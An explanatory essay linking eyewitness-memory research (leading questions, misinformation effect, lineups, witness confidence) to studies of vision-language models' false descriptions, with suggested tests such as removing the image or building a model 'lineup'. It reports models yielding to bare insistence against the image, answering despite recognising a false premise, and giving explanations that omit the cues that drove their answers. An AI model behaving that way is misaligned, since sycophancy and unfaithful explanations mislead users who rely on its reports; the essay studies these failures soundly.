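Asking a model whether it saw something or supplied it itself may not work, because the model may be unable to tell. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) gives one reason for this doubt. It suggests that some mirages are guesses from the text of the question, while in others the model forms a false internal picture and answers from that. The evidence is patterns in the internal activity of two open models, but the paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis and does not test what causes the patterns.

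Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested source reports directly by planting content inside models. A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text and images. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as "dog", the researchers recorded the activations when they asked the model about dogs and subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words. They then added this pattern to the activations while the model wrote its answer:

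$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here h is the original activation, v̂ is the concept's pattern scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. In the main experiment α was 0.2, so the added pattern was a fifth as large as the original activation.

In the prompt, the researchers explained that an experimenter might inject a "thought" separate from the image. They asked for the main object in the image, whether there was an injected thought, and what it was. Of six models, only Google's Gemma 3 27B could reliably name injected concepts. With a plain grey image, it named the concept as a thought, without also listing it as visible, in 35% of trials. It reported an injected thought in only 3 of the 972 trials where nothing was injected. When the researchers asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the injected word in 3% of trials, so the injection was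 not simply making it say the word.

When the image showed some other object, correct reports of the thought fell from 35% to 3%, although the model usually still named the visible object correctly. It also confused the two sources, listing the injected concept as visible in 23% of trials with the grey image, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the researchers deleted the sentence stating that thoughts were separate from the image, correct reports fell to 10% and the model listed the concept as visible in 65% of trials.

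The researchers then asked the model for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts, and this time injected the concept into the image tokens. The object appeared in 87% of captions with the injection and in none without it. In a related test, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. But when the researchers asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the model answered yes in at most 19% of cases, compared with 7% without the injection. Asking directly about a surprising item in a caption may therefore expose an error.

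The caption result is weaker evidence of source confusion than it looks. The language model receives the picture only through the image tokens, so changing them is much like altering the photograph. A person shown an altered photograph would report the added object too. The trials with the grey image are better evidence because the researchers left the image tokens alone and the model still listed the concept as visible.

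These experiments show that a model's saying "I can see a dog" is not good evidence that the idea of a dog came from the image. They can't show how often models make this mistake in normal use, where nobody injects concepts into them. As Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments also don't establish that everyday false descriptions arise this way. A model might also distinguish sources better in ordinary work than in an experiment unlike anything in its training.

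The cues that Johnson and Raye described cannot replace a reliable source report. Sensory detail is some evidence that a person is remembering a real event, but Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of absent images and their descriptions of real ones.

### The removed-image control

A user can get better evidence by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. The procedure has four steps:

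1. Confirm that the file arrived. The software's record of what it sent may be enough. For a stronger check, print a random four-digit number in the margin of the image and ask the model to read it. A model without the image would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.
2. Ask the original question in a new conversation with no image, then with a blank one, then with a different image of the same kind for which the correct answer is known to be different. Keep the wording the same and don't mention the change.
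3. Repeat each version several times, because a model's answers can vary.
4. Compare the answers. If they stay the same whatever the image, they are not evidence about what it shows.

Suppose a factory wants to use a model to check from photographs whether valves are open. In normal operation, 90% of the valves are open. The factory tests two models on 100 photographs of open valves, 100 of closed valves and 100 blank images.

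| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Says "open" when the valve is open | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Says "open" when the valve is closed | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Says "open" when the image is blank | 92 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy in normal operation | 86.5% | 90% |
| Share of "open" reports that are correct | 90.5% | 98.8% |

The two models have similar accuracy in normal operation, but model B's reports are much more useful. Before any report, the chance that a valve is open is 90%. A report of "open" raises it to only 90.5% if it comes from model A, but to 98.8% if it comes from model B. The blank images do not reveal this difference, because both models usually report "open" when given one. Only the photographs of closed valves show that model A hardly uses the image. Model B is useful when the photograph arrives, but it needs protection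 against failed uploads.

The comparison can be harder to interpret for a single report. A model may give the same answer with and without the image because the image shows what one would expect. A different answer doesn't prove that the model used the image correctly, because it may have invented both answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues class such cases as ambiguous. The replacement image also needs to be chosen carefully, because it may happen to support the original answer. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, two people judging the models' answers disagreed in 46 of 140 cases when the replacement was a different image of the same kind, and in 13 of 140 when it was blank.

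Blind users cannot easily check that a replacement image is suitable, but the makers of their tools can build in an automatic check. Miah and colleagues designed one that uses a separate model to compare the question with each part of the image before the main model answers. The check let through about 10% of the blank and unrelated images and classified 83.5% of all inputs correctly. A version that combined several checks increased processing time by about 6.5%.

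### Why a human witness allows no such control

Researchers can ask a model the same question in a new conversation without the photograph, and the model will have no trace of the photograph or of its earlier answer. They can't do this with a witness, who still remembers the event and the earlier answer. The first interview may also have changed the witness's memory. The police could not have shown the girl in Lemon Grove a different attacker to find out whether her description would change.

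The closest equivalent is a blank lineup, in which the police first show the witness only people they know to be innocent. A witness who picks someone was willing to choose when the culprit was absent, which is a reason to doubt a later choice. But the test doesn't measure how well the witness saw the culprit. To judge that, investigators have to examine the scene, for instance by standing where the witness stood, at the same hour, to check whether a face would have been visible.

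## Asking about a scene without suggesting the answer

Even when a model has received the right image, the wording of a question can put a false detail into its answer. Lawyers call a question leading if it suggests the answer the questioner wants, and American courts usually don't let lawyers ask their own witnesses such questions. "Was the car red?" is mildly leading. The suggestion is harder to notice in "How fast was the red car going?" because the question presupposes the colour, and a witness can answer it without considering whether the car was red.

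### The verb and the broken glass

The best-known experiments on such questions come from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Some questionnaires replaced "hit" with another verb. Students who read "smashed into" gave an average estimate of 40.8 mph, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speeds affected the estimates much less. The average was 37.7 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two staged at 40.

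In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a four-second car accident. Fifty were then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, 50 were asked the same question with "hit", and 50 were not asked about speed. A week later, all 150 were asked, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film had shown none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed. So the verb may explain about ten of the 16 false reports, and most of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

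Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, then tested questions that take an object for granted. She ran four experiments with 490 people in total. In one, students watched a film of a white sports car on a country road, and she asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, though the film showed no barn. A week later, about 17% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with fewer than 3% of students whose question had not mentioned one.

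Most later studies also showed people an event, supplied a false detail, and then tested what they reported. In one experiment, people saw slides of a red car at a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. When asked to choose between slides of the two signs, 41% picked the stop sign, compared with 75% of people whose question had correctly mentioned a stop sign. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when a false detail supplied after an event appears in a witness's account.

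### Whether suggestion changes the memory or only the answer

Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations for their first result. A student unsure whether to write 30 or 40 mph might choose 40 because of the word "smashed", with no change in the memory. Or the word might change the memory itself, so that the student recalled a worse crash. They preferred the second explanation because it also explained the reports of glass. Even among students who had all estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

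Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, argued that the usual test could not show whether a false account damages people's memory of what they saw. Their participants saw slides that included a hammer and then read an account that mentioned either a screwdriver or just a tool. The usual test asks whether the tool was a hammer or a screwdriver. Suppose 50 of every 100 people remember the hammer and the other 50 never noticed it. If the account mentions just a tool, those 50 guess, 25 of them guess right, and the group scores 75%. If the account mentions a screwdriver, suppose 40 of those 50 recall reading about it and choose it, while the other ten guess and five are right. The score falls to 55%, even though the account made nobody forget the hammer.

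McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore replaced the screwdriver in the test with a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. In the example, people who never noticed the tool now have to guess between a hammer and a wrench, so the misled group should score 75% again. If the suggestion had erased the hammer from 20 people's memories, the misled group would score only 65%. Across six experiments, misled participants scored 37% on the usual test, compared with 72% for the others. On the modified test, misled participants scored 72% and the others scored 75%. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the suggestion had not damaged the memory of the hammer.

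Critics replied that the modified test could miss a small effect. If a suggestion erased the memory in 6% of people, half of those would guess right, so the score would fall by only three points. McCloskey and Zaragoza found a difference of that size. The test also can't detect a memory that blends features of both tools.

Stephen Lindsay's *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details* (1990) gives a stronger reason to think that some misled witnesses are sincerely mistaken. Lindsay told participants, truthfully, that whatever the account had said on the tested points was wrong, so they had good reason to avoid its details. When the account and the slides were hard to tell apart in memory, participants still reported some of the account's details as things they had seen. This is a failure of source monitoring, and it can happen even if the original memory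 survives.

Some misled witnesses fill a gap in their memory, some trust the questioner over themselves, and some can't tell where a detail came from. A juror hears the same false report in each case, but the cause affects what an investigator can do about it. A warning or a better question may help a witness who was filling a gap or deferring to the questioner, while a witness who has lost track of the source may repeat the false detail even if the police ask neutral questions.

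### Questions to models about objects that are not there

Researchers have built close counterparts of the barn question for vision-language models. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) chose objects that would fit a photograph but were missing from it, such as a baseball cap in a picture of a batter. They asked five small open models whether the object was in the picture, and separately asked a question that assumed it was, such as what logo appeared on the batter's cap. On one set of about 3,000 photographs, the models recognized an object 93% to 99% of the time if it was present. When asked whether a missing object was there, they correctly said it was absent 55% to 87% of the time. When the question assumed the object was there, they pointed out the mistake only 6% to 65% of the time.

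A missing cap is plausible because of the scene. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, instead chose missing objects that look like something in the picture, and added a useful control. They tested ten models on 258 photographs with four kinds of question. For a photograph of someone holding a newspaper, the questions would run like this:

| Question | Correct reply | Average accuracy |
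|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 78% |
| Is the television in the upper or the lower half? | There is no television | 73% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 44% |

Combining a false assumption with a resemblance did the most harm, though a false assumption about an ordinary missing object and a resemblance each did some harm separately. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, rejected 75% of the false assumptions about lookalikes, and the smallest version of Gemma 3 rejected 2%. Neither study included the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

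The figure of 44% also mixes two kinds of reply. If someone points at a newspaper and asks where the magazine is, a helpful listener may answer without correcting the word. Wang and colleagues found that models most often went wrong in the same way, by treating the real object as the one in the question. Such an answer may be good enough for a user who only wants the object's position, but it is dangerous if the user later relies on it as evidence that there was a magazine.

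Another example can't be explained this way. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-Plus whether the licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, its written reasoning included "I'm confident there is no license plate. But I have to answer the question." The model then considered which of two other signs the user might have in mind, and answered "right". In the five models that can work with or without written reasoning, using it lowered the rejection of false assumptions about lookalikes from 61% to 40%.

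False assumptions can be about more than objects. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested four older open models on 13 kinds of false assumption, including wrong numbers, misread text and wrong spatial relations. The models were right 58% to 71% of the time when they treated an assumption as true, and 73% to 84% of the time when they treated one as false. These percentages depend on how many of the test's assumptions were false, but they suggest that the models accepted assumptions too readily.

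Training can reduce the problem, but it can also make a model do worse on questions whose assumptions are true. Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to prefer answers that matched the picture, and its rate of rejecting false assumptions on their test rose from 58% to 83%. On a separate test that also included true assumptions, the rate rose from 19% to 75%, but the model's success on questions with true assumptions fell from 88% to 70%. Counting accepted true assumptions as hits and accepted false ones as false alarms, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. The model became more sceptical, as jurors did after the New Jersey instruction, but unlike the jurors it also became much better at telling true assumptions from false ones.

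### False text beside a picture

A suggestion can also be a plain statement, like the account of the screwdriver. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. They then gave the models text that argued for a wrong option. For a photograph of a bird in flight, one version of the text quoted a supposed expert in image processing who stated that the bird was sitting with its wings folded.

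After one such message, the models answered 52% of the questions correctly on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85% of its correct answers, GPT-4o kept 70% and GPT-4o-mini kept 16%. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and Zhang and colleagues turned off their reasoning modes. The test included only questions the models had first answered correctly, so ordinary variation in their answers could only lower the scores, but variation alone is very unlikely to explain a fall this large on easy questions.

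Bare insistence on a wrong answer misled the two strongest models more often than arguments, claims of expertise or appeals to emotion did. GPT-4o kept 80% to 87% of its correct answers under the other kinds of pressure, but only 26% under bare insistence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91% to 94% and 62%. Bare insistence gives a model no new reason to doubt the picture, so this looks more like sycophancy than persuasion. A model may treat "Actually, the truth is" as a user's correction and go along with it, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

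### Suggestions that the explanation leaves out

A user might hope to detect a suggestion's influence by reading the model's explanation. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this with pictures of coloured polygons and a question about the colour of one of them. They left that polygon unchanged but added marks to the picture that presented a wrong option as correct, and in some trials they also added a written hint for the same option. They counted only the 50 of 100 scenes in which the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly without these cues.

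With the marks alone, the model chose the endorsed wrong colour in 44 of the 50 scenes, and in 40 of them its explanation did not mention the marks. With the written hint added, it chose the wrong colour in 49 scenes. Only six of those 49 explanations mentioned neither cue, but 35 mentioned the written hint and not the marks. Someone who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved, when its answers had become slightly worse.

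The model followed the suggestion in 43 of 49 scenes even when the text attributed it to an earlier annotator who might be wrong. Asking a model to describe its evidence first and acknowledge any cues did not reliably reduce errors. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran smaller tests on the cheaper versions of current models. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On recoloured photographs, it followed them in none of 48. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 cases on the first task and 2 of 49 on the second, and mentioned them in most of the cases where it followed them. The samples are too small to rank the models, but the difference between tasks is large. Suggestion seems to matter most when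 the picture leaves the model unsure, as it does when students have to estimate a speed. Comparing the model's answers with and without the cue is safer than looking for the cue in its explanation.

### Repeating the memory experiment on a model

The dispute over human memory has lasted partly because nobody can remove a suggestion from a witness and show the event again. With a model, a researcher can do both:

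1. In a new conversation, show the picture and ask a neutral question, such as whether it contains a magazine.
2. In another new conversation, show the same picture and ask where the magazine is.
3. Without leaving that conversation, ask the neutral question.
4. Start again with only the picture and the neutral question.

If the model reports a magazine at the third step but not at the first or the fourth, the suggestion affected its answers only while the text remained in its input. This is the expected result, because an ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. The fourth step is still worth running because some chat products carry notes from one conversation to the next, and those notes could include a false detail.

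Published experiments already cover much of this comparison. When Wang and colleagues asked reasoning models loaded questions about lookalikes, more than two thirds of the errors came on photographs where the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked neutrally. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. But Zhang and colleagues used 920 questions that every model had answered correctly without the false text. In both studies the picture was still there and the model could often use it, so the suggestion had changed the answer without destroying the information.

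McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test would show how much the model still uses the picture when false text accompanies it. The tester shows the model a picture of a hammer with text that mentions a screwdriver, then asks it to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the model chooses the hammer as often as it does without the text, the text changes its answer only when the screwdriver is one of the choices. If it chooses the hammer less often, the text has also made it rely less on the picture.

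As long as someone has kept the picture, the simple remedy for a suspect answer is therefore to ask the question again without the suggestion. Once the software has discarded the picture and kept only notes, a false detail in them may be impossible to correct, as it is for a witness who no longer knows where a memory came from.

### Open questions before specific ones

Police interviewers try to avoid suggestion by letting the witness speak first. The best-studied method is the cognitive interview, which psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again and report everything, including details that seem unimportant. The witness may also recount the events in a different order or describe them from another position. In the later version, the interviewer starts with an open request to describe what happened,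 does not interrupt, and then asks specific questions based on what the witness has said.

Günter Köhnken and colleagues (1999), in *The Cognitive Interview*, combined the results of the experiments up to that date. Witnesses given a cognitive interview reported many more correct details than those given a standard interview. They also reported somewhat more wrong details, because they said more, but the share of details that were correct was similar, at 85% compared with 82% in the standard interview.

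Only some of these techniques are useful with a model. Picturing the scene again and changing the order help a person to retrieve memories, but a model with the picture in its input has nothing to retrieve. Asking it to report everything could do harm, because it may push the model to describe parts of the picture that it can barely make out. Asking open questions before direct ones is still useful. "What is the person on the bench holding?" assumes that they are holding something, but it does not supply the word "magazine". "Describe the person on the bench" assumes still less. If a description leaves out an object, that is only weak evidence that the object is missing from the picture, so a user who needs to know should then ask about it directly.

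Even a neutral question can affect the next answer. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models a table with numbered blocks. A figure called the director stood on the far side, and a partition hid the largest block from the director. The director said "move the largest block", and the model had to say which one it would move. The expected answer was the largest block the director could see.

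When Guo and colleagues began by asking which blocks the director could see, the share of replies that chose the hidden block rose by 12 to 88 percentage points in six GPT models, and by 17 points in Qwen3.8-27B. Yet the models mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. Asking first about the number of blocks had little effect on the GPT models. Guo and colleagues suggest that the question about the director's view made the models read the request that followed as one about their own view. When the prompt stated that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and was not referring to them, fewer than 1% of replies listed the visible blocks correctly but chose the hidden block.

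Guo and colleagues detected no such effect in Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B, and GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even after the extra question. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, asking first what the director could see raised the share of correct moves from 12% to 59%. A user therefore cannot tell in advance whether a preliminary question will help or hurt. Asking it in a separate message of the same conversation still raised choices of the hidden block by 28 to 95 points in the three GPT models tested that way, so a user who wants both an open description and a specific answer should get each in a new conversation.

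### How a lineup protects against suggestion

The most suggestive question in police work is "Is this the man?" asked about a single photograph, which is how Glover identified Brathwaite. A lineup instead shows the suspect among fillers, typically five people the police know are innocent. The fillers need to fit the witness's description of the culprit so that the suspect does not stand out. A witness who is guessing will then usually pick a filler, and the police will know the choice is wrong.

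A witness may still assume that the culprit must be in the lineup and choose whoever looks most like him. Police therefore warn witnesses that the culprit may be absent. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later showed them lineups (*Eyewitness Identification: Lineup Instructions and the Absence of the Offender*, 1981). When the vandal was absent, 78% of the students picked an innocent person if the instructions implied he was there, compared with 33% if the instructions allowed them to choose nobody. The fairer instructions did not reduce correct identifications when the vandal was present.

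The third protection is blind administration, in which the officer who runs the lineup does not know which person is the suspect. *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge on Eyewitness Identification* (Sarah Greathouse and Margaret Bull Kovera, 2009) compared administrators who knew with those who did not. When other conditions also encouraged witnesses to choose someone, witnesses tended to pick the suspect more often and fillers less often if the administrator knew who the suspect was. This can hide mistakes, because investigators know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong but may not know that a suspect is innocent. Uriah Courtney's photo array lacked this protection.

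### What choices of fillers reveal

Filler choices are useful because fillers are lineup members known to be innocent, so a witness who picks one is certainly wrong. Gary Wells, Margaret Bull Kovera and colleagues (2020) combined 11 studies of real police lineups in a review of lineup procedures for the American Psychology-Law Society. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41% of lineups, a filler in about 24%, and nobody in the rest. The police do not know how many of the suspects were guilty, but the filler choices give a minimum for the number of wrong identifications.

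In a fair lineup an innocent suspect should attract about as many choices as the average filler. If F is the share of all lineups in which the witness picks a filler, and n is the number of fillers, then

$$\text{share of lineups in which the witness picks an innocent suspect} \le \frac{F}{n}$$

The formula gives an upper limit because some filler choices come from lineups in which the suspect is guilty. With five fillers, the limit is 24% divided by five, or about 4.8% of lineups. Since witnesses pick the suspect in 41% of lineups, at most about 12% of those identifications would be false.

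The calculation assumes that the lineups are fair. Suppose instead that in every lineup, as in Courtney's, only two fillers fit the description, and that witnesses who guess choose only among those two and the suspect. An innocent suspect would then be chosen half as often as all the fillers together. With the same filler choices, the limit would rise to 12% of lineups, and up to 29% of the identifications could be false.

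### A lineup for a model

A user can put a question to a model in the same form. Suppose a delivery company reviews blurred stills from a gate camera to find out which of its identical vans someone took out at night. For each still, the key records point to one van, and they show that five others were locked in the depot. The company could ask "Is this van 14?", but then it could not tell from the answers how often the model says yes to the wrong van. It could instead set up a lineup:

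1. List the suspected number with the five numbers that the records rule out. They should have the same number of digits and be about as easy to confuse with one another.
2. Add "none of these" and "cannot tell", and state that the van's number may be missing from the list.
3. Let software shuffle the order for each question, in case the model favours a particular position.
4. Remove anything that reveals the suspected number, including file names and earlier messages, and start a new conversation for each still.
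5. Decide before reading the answers how to count vague ones.

The last two steps take the place of blind administration. If the model receives the file's name, a name like "van14_theft.jpg" could give away the suspected number, as an officer's glance might give away the suspect. An investigator who hopes to find van 14 might also count "possibly 14" as an identification but "possibly 17" as a failure to read the number.

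Suppose the model picks the suspected van in 90 of 200 stills, one of the ruled-out vans in 30, and neither in the other 80. If the model is no more likely to pick the suspected number by mistake than the average ruled-out number, at most about six of the 90 identifications are false, and at least 93% are correct. But the company should also check how the 30 errors are spread. If the model picked the number most like the suspected one in 22 of them, the average is misleading, and a cautious estimate would allow for 22 false identifications, which leaves at least 76% correct.

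Asking about one still 200 times would not support the same calculation. If blur makes a 1 look like a 7, the model may make the same mistake every time, however the software shuffles the list. Repeating the question measures how much the model's answers vary, but estimating how often it is wrong requires different stills.

The option "none of these" helps only if the model uses it when it should. Atsuyuki Miyai and colleagues, in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2025), removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about images and found that many models that did well on the ordinary questions did badly on these. The reply about the missing licence plate shows how this can happen. Qwen3.5-Plus was offered only left and right, and it chose one even though it had identified that neither was correct. Strict output rules had a similar effect on GPT-5.2 when charts were missing. But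 evidence from forced choices doesn't show how often current models pick "none of these" when it is offered.

The company can measure how often its own model makes false identifications. For some stills in which it already knows the van's number, it leaves that number off the list, so any van the model picks is wrong. For other known stills, it includes the number to check that the model doesn't simply choose "none of these" whenever a picture is blurred. If the model picks a van from 20 of 100 lists without the correct number, and each list has six equally plausible numbers, it falsely picks any given number about 3.3% of the time. The police can only estimate this rate for real lineups, because they rarely know for certain that the culprit is absent.

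## What an eyewitness's stated confidence shows

A witness who picks someone from a lineup can also say how sure they are. For decades psychologists advised courts to give this stated confidence little weight, partly because confident witnesses had sent so many innocent people to prison. Wixted and Wells (2017) argued in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that this advice didn't account for when the witness stated their confidence. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett had examined convictions that DNA tests later overturned, and in every case with a mistaken identification, the witness was highly confident at the trial. But most of these witnesses, like the girl in Lemon Grove, had been unsure when they first identified the person.

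Courts had drawn a broader conclusion. New Jersey's instruction tells jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy", and in 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors they could consider a witness's certainty. Wixted and Wells agree that certainty at trial is suspect. Their claim concerns only the first statement of confidence, and they think ignoring it can harm innocent suspects, because a jury may then overlook the witness's initial hesitation.

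### From a weak correlation to the confidence-accuracy curve

The case against relying on a witness's confidence was based on its weak correlation with accuracy. Correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly, and most early experiments found values between 0 and 0.2. A 1995 review by Siegfried Sporer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone, but later authors often cited the review as evidence of a weak relation.

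But the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are right exactly as often as their confidence implies. Suppose half of the witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. The correlation is only 0.22. If the two halves instead said 10% and 90%, and were right that often, it would be 0.8. The correlation depends on how widely confidence varies among witnesses, which doesn't help a jury judge a particular witness.

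A jury needs to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty when a witness identifies him with a given level of confidence, c. Researchers calculate this as

$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \frac{G_c}{G_c + I_c}$$

where G is the number of guilty suspects whom witnesses identify with that confidence and I is the number of innocent ones. Plotting the result for each level gives the confidence-accuracy curve.

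This measure leaves out choices of fillers, which makes accuracy look much higher. In one experiment, witnesses who were at least 90% confident were right about 85% of the time when choices of fillers counted as errors. Suppose that of 100 such witnesses, 85 pick the culprit and 15 pick someone from a six-person lineup that doesn't include the culprit. Only one person in each lineup is the suspect, so about 2.5 of those 15 witnesses would pick the suspect, and the police would know that the others were mistaken. Of the 87.5 suspects identified, 85, or 97%, would be guilty.

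Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of 15 experiments in this way. Of the suspects whom witnesses identified with the lowest confidence (0–20%), 63.7% were guilty, compared with 97.1% at the highest confidence (90–100%). In individual experiments, the figure ranged from 37.5% to 83.3% at the lowest level, but only from 94.2% to 99.7% at the highest. About half of the lineups in such experiments contain the culprit, so guessing would give about 50%.

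### Pristine conditions

The 97% figure applies to what Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions. This means the police test the witness's memory for the first time, before anything has contaminated it, and record the witness's confidence at the moment of the identification. They also use the usual protections against suggestion: a single suspect who does not stand out from the fillers, a warning that the culprit may not be in the lineup, and an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect.

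If the suspect stands out in the lineup, even a highly confident identification can be unreliable. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's photograph was a slightly altered picture of the culprit, and accuracy at the highest confidence fell to about 70%. In another, it was about 66% when only the suspect had the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye, and about 86% when the lineup was fair. Wixted and Wells could not explain why accuracy in that experiment was lower than usual even in the fair lineups.

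A suspect may also stand out because of how the police found him. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault that another man committed. He became a suspect because he resembled a sketch the victim had helped produce, so he was likely to resemble her memory of the attacker too.

Low confidence is a warning that the identification may be wrong, however well the police ran the lineup. High confidence may still be informative after a badly run lineup, but less so. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, three commentators on the review argued that a jury may learn more from the witness's confidence than from whether the conditions were pristine.

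### The Houston study

*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compared a study by the Houston police with a similar laboratory study to find out whether these experimental results hold for real crimes.

The Houston study covered 348 lineups from robbery investigations. The officers running the lineups did not know who the suspect was, and the witnesses rated their identifications as "weak tentative", "strong tentative" or "positive". Conditions were far from ideal, since most of the robbers had a weapon and most identifications were of someone of a different race from the witness.

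Nobody knows how many of the suspects were guilty, so Wixted and Mickes estimated the number with a model from signal detection theory. The model assumes that each face in a lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree. The strength of the match varies around an average of 0 for fillers and innocent suspects and d′ for the culprit, measured in standard deviations. The witness considers only the face with the strongest match and picks it if the match exceeds a response criterion. Two higher criteria separate low, medium and high confidence.

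The researchers adjusted d′, the criteria and the share of guilty suspects until the model's predictions matched the actual counts as closely as possible. They can estimate the share of guilty suspects because a culprit attracts many confident choices, while a lineup without him produces mostly rejections and hesitant choices spread evenly over the faces. The best estimate was that 35% of the suspects were guilty, and a share of 50% fitted the counts significantly worse.

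The model put accuracy at high confidence at about 97% if half the suspects were guilty. With a base rate of 35%, Bayes' rule lowers this to about 95%. Dividing the choices of fillers by five gives an upper limit on the number of false identifications, and so a check that does not require the full model:

| Confidence | Witness picked the suspect | Witness picked a filler | Minimum share of identified suspects who were guilty |
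|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 95% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 76% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 28% |

Both calculations assume fair lineups, and critics have suggested that innocent suspects in Houston may have stood out. Wixted and Mickes reply that 48 people who knew only the witnesses' descriptions could not pick out the suspects better than chance. They also refitted the model to allow innocent suspects to match the witness's memory better than fillers, and found no sign that they did. But they had shown that this method detects bias in simulations of up to 200,000 decisions, and with only 348 real decisions it could miss a modest bias.

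### The viewing-distance study

In the laboratory study, by Nydia Ayala and colleagues, 6,230 people saw a culprit at one of five simulated distances, from 10 to 210 feet, and then viewed a lineup. If half the suspects are guilty, the published counts give an accuracy of about 79% at low confidence, 90% at medium confidence and 97% at high confidence. The last figure matches Houston's 97%, which supports the model. A further test also supports it. Wixted and Mickes combined the lineups with and without the culprit, as if they did not know which was which, and used the model to estimate how many suspects were guilty. The estimate was 45% for one set of lineups, where the true figure was 50%, and 60% for another, where it was 61%.

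Both studies also compared simultaneous lineups, which show all the faces at once, with sequential lineups, which show them one at a time. Innocent suspects ran about the same risk either way, although many psychologists had believed that sequential lineups protect them better. Witnesses were better at recognising the culprit in simultaneous lineups. Discriminability was 2.9 for simultaneous and 2.0 for sequential lineups in Houston, and 2.0 and 1.7 in the laboratory.

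### Whether high confidence survives a poor view

As the distance grew, people in the laboratory study became much less willing to express high confidence. A third of those at 10 feet identified a suspect with high confidence, compared with fewer than 3% at 210 feet. The few who remained confident were still mostly right about suspects:

| Distance | High-confidence choices that fell on a suspect, not a filler | High-confidence identifications of suspects that were correct |
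|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 feet | 88% | 98% |
| 110 and 160 feet | 73% | 96% |
| 210 feet | just over half | 89% |

The difference between the two columns explains one dispute. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) reanalysed the Houston data and found that 87% of high-confidence choices were of the suspect when the view was good, but only 71% were when at least two conditions were poor. They concluded that a poor view makes confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes point out that the laboratory study had almost the same percentages, even though the accuracy of suspect identifications there hardly changed.

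Confident witnesses make more mistakes after a poor view, but when they err in a fair lineup, they mostly pick fillers, which does no harm. A juror assessing the identification of a suspect can therefore rely on the right-hand column. When the police show the witness only the suspect, there are no fillers to pick by mistake, and Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of high-confidence identifications at about 80%.

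Other experiments have found a real drop. In one by Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020), accuracy at high confidence was about 97% at 3 metres but 63% at 20 metres, where people could barely tell the culprit from anyone else (d′ was 0.29). Wixted and Mickes give this result little weight because it rests on only 19 high-confidence identifications of suspects, and a few careless participants could have distorted it. But about seven of those 19 suspects were innocent, a number they estimated by dividing the confident wrong choices from lineups without the culprit by six. That implies about 42 confident choices of innocent people, which is a lot to blame on carelessness.

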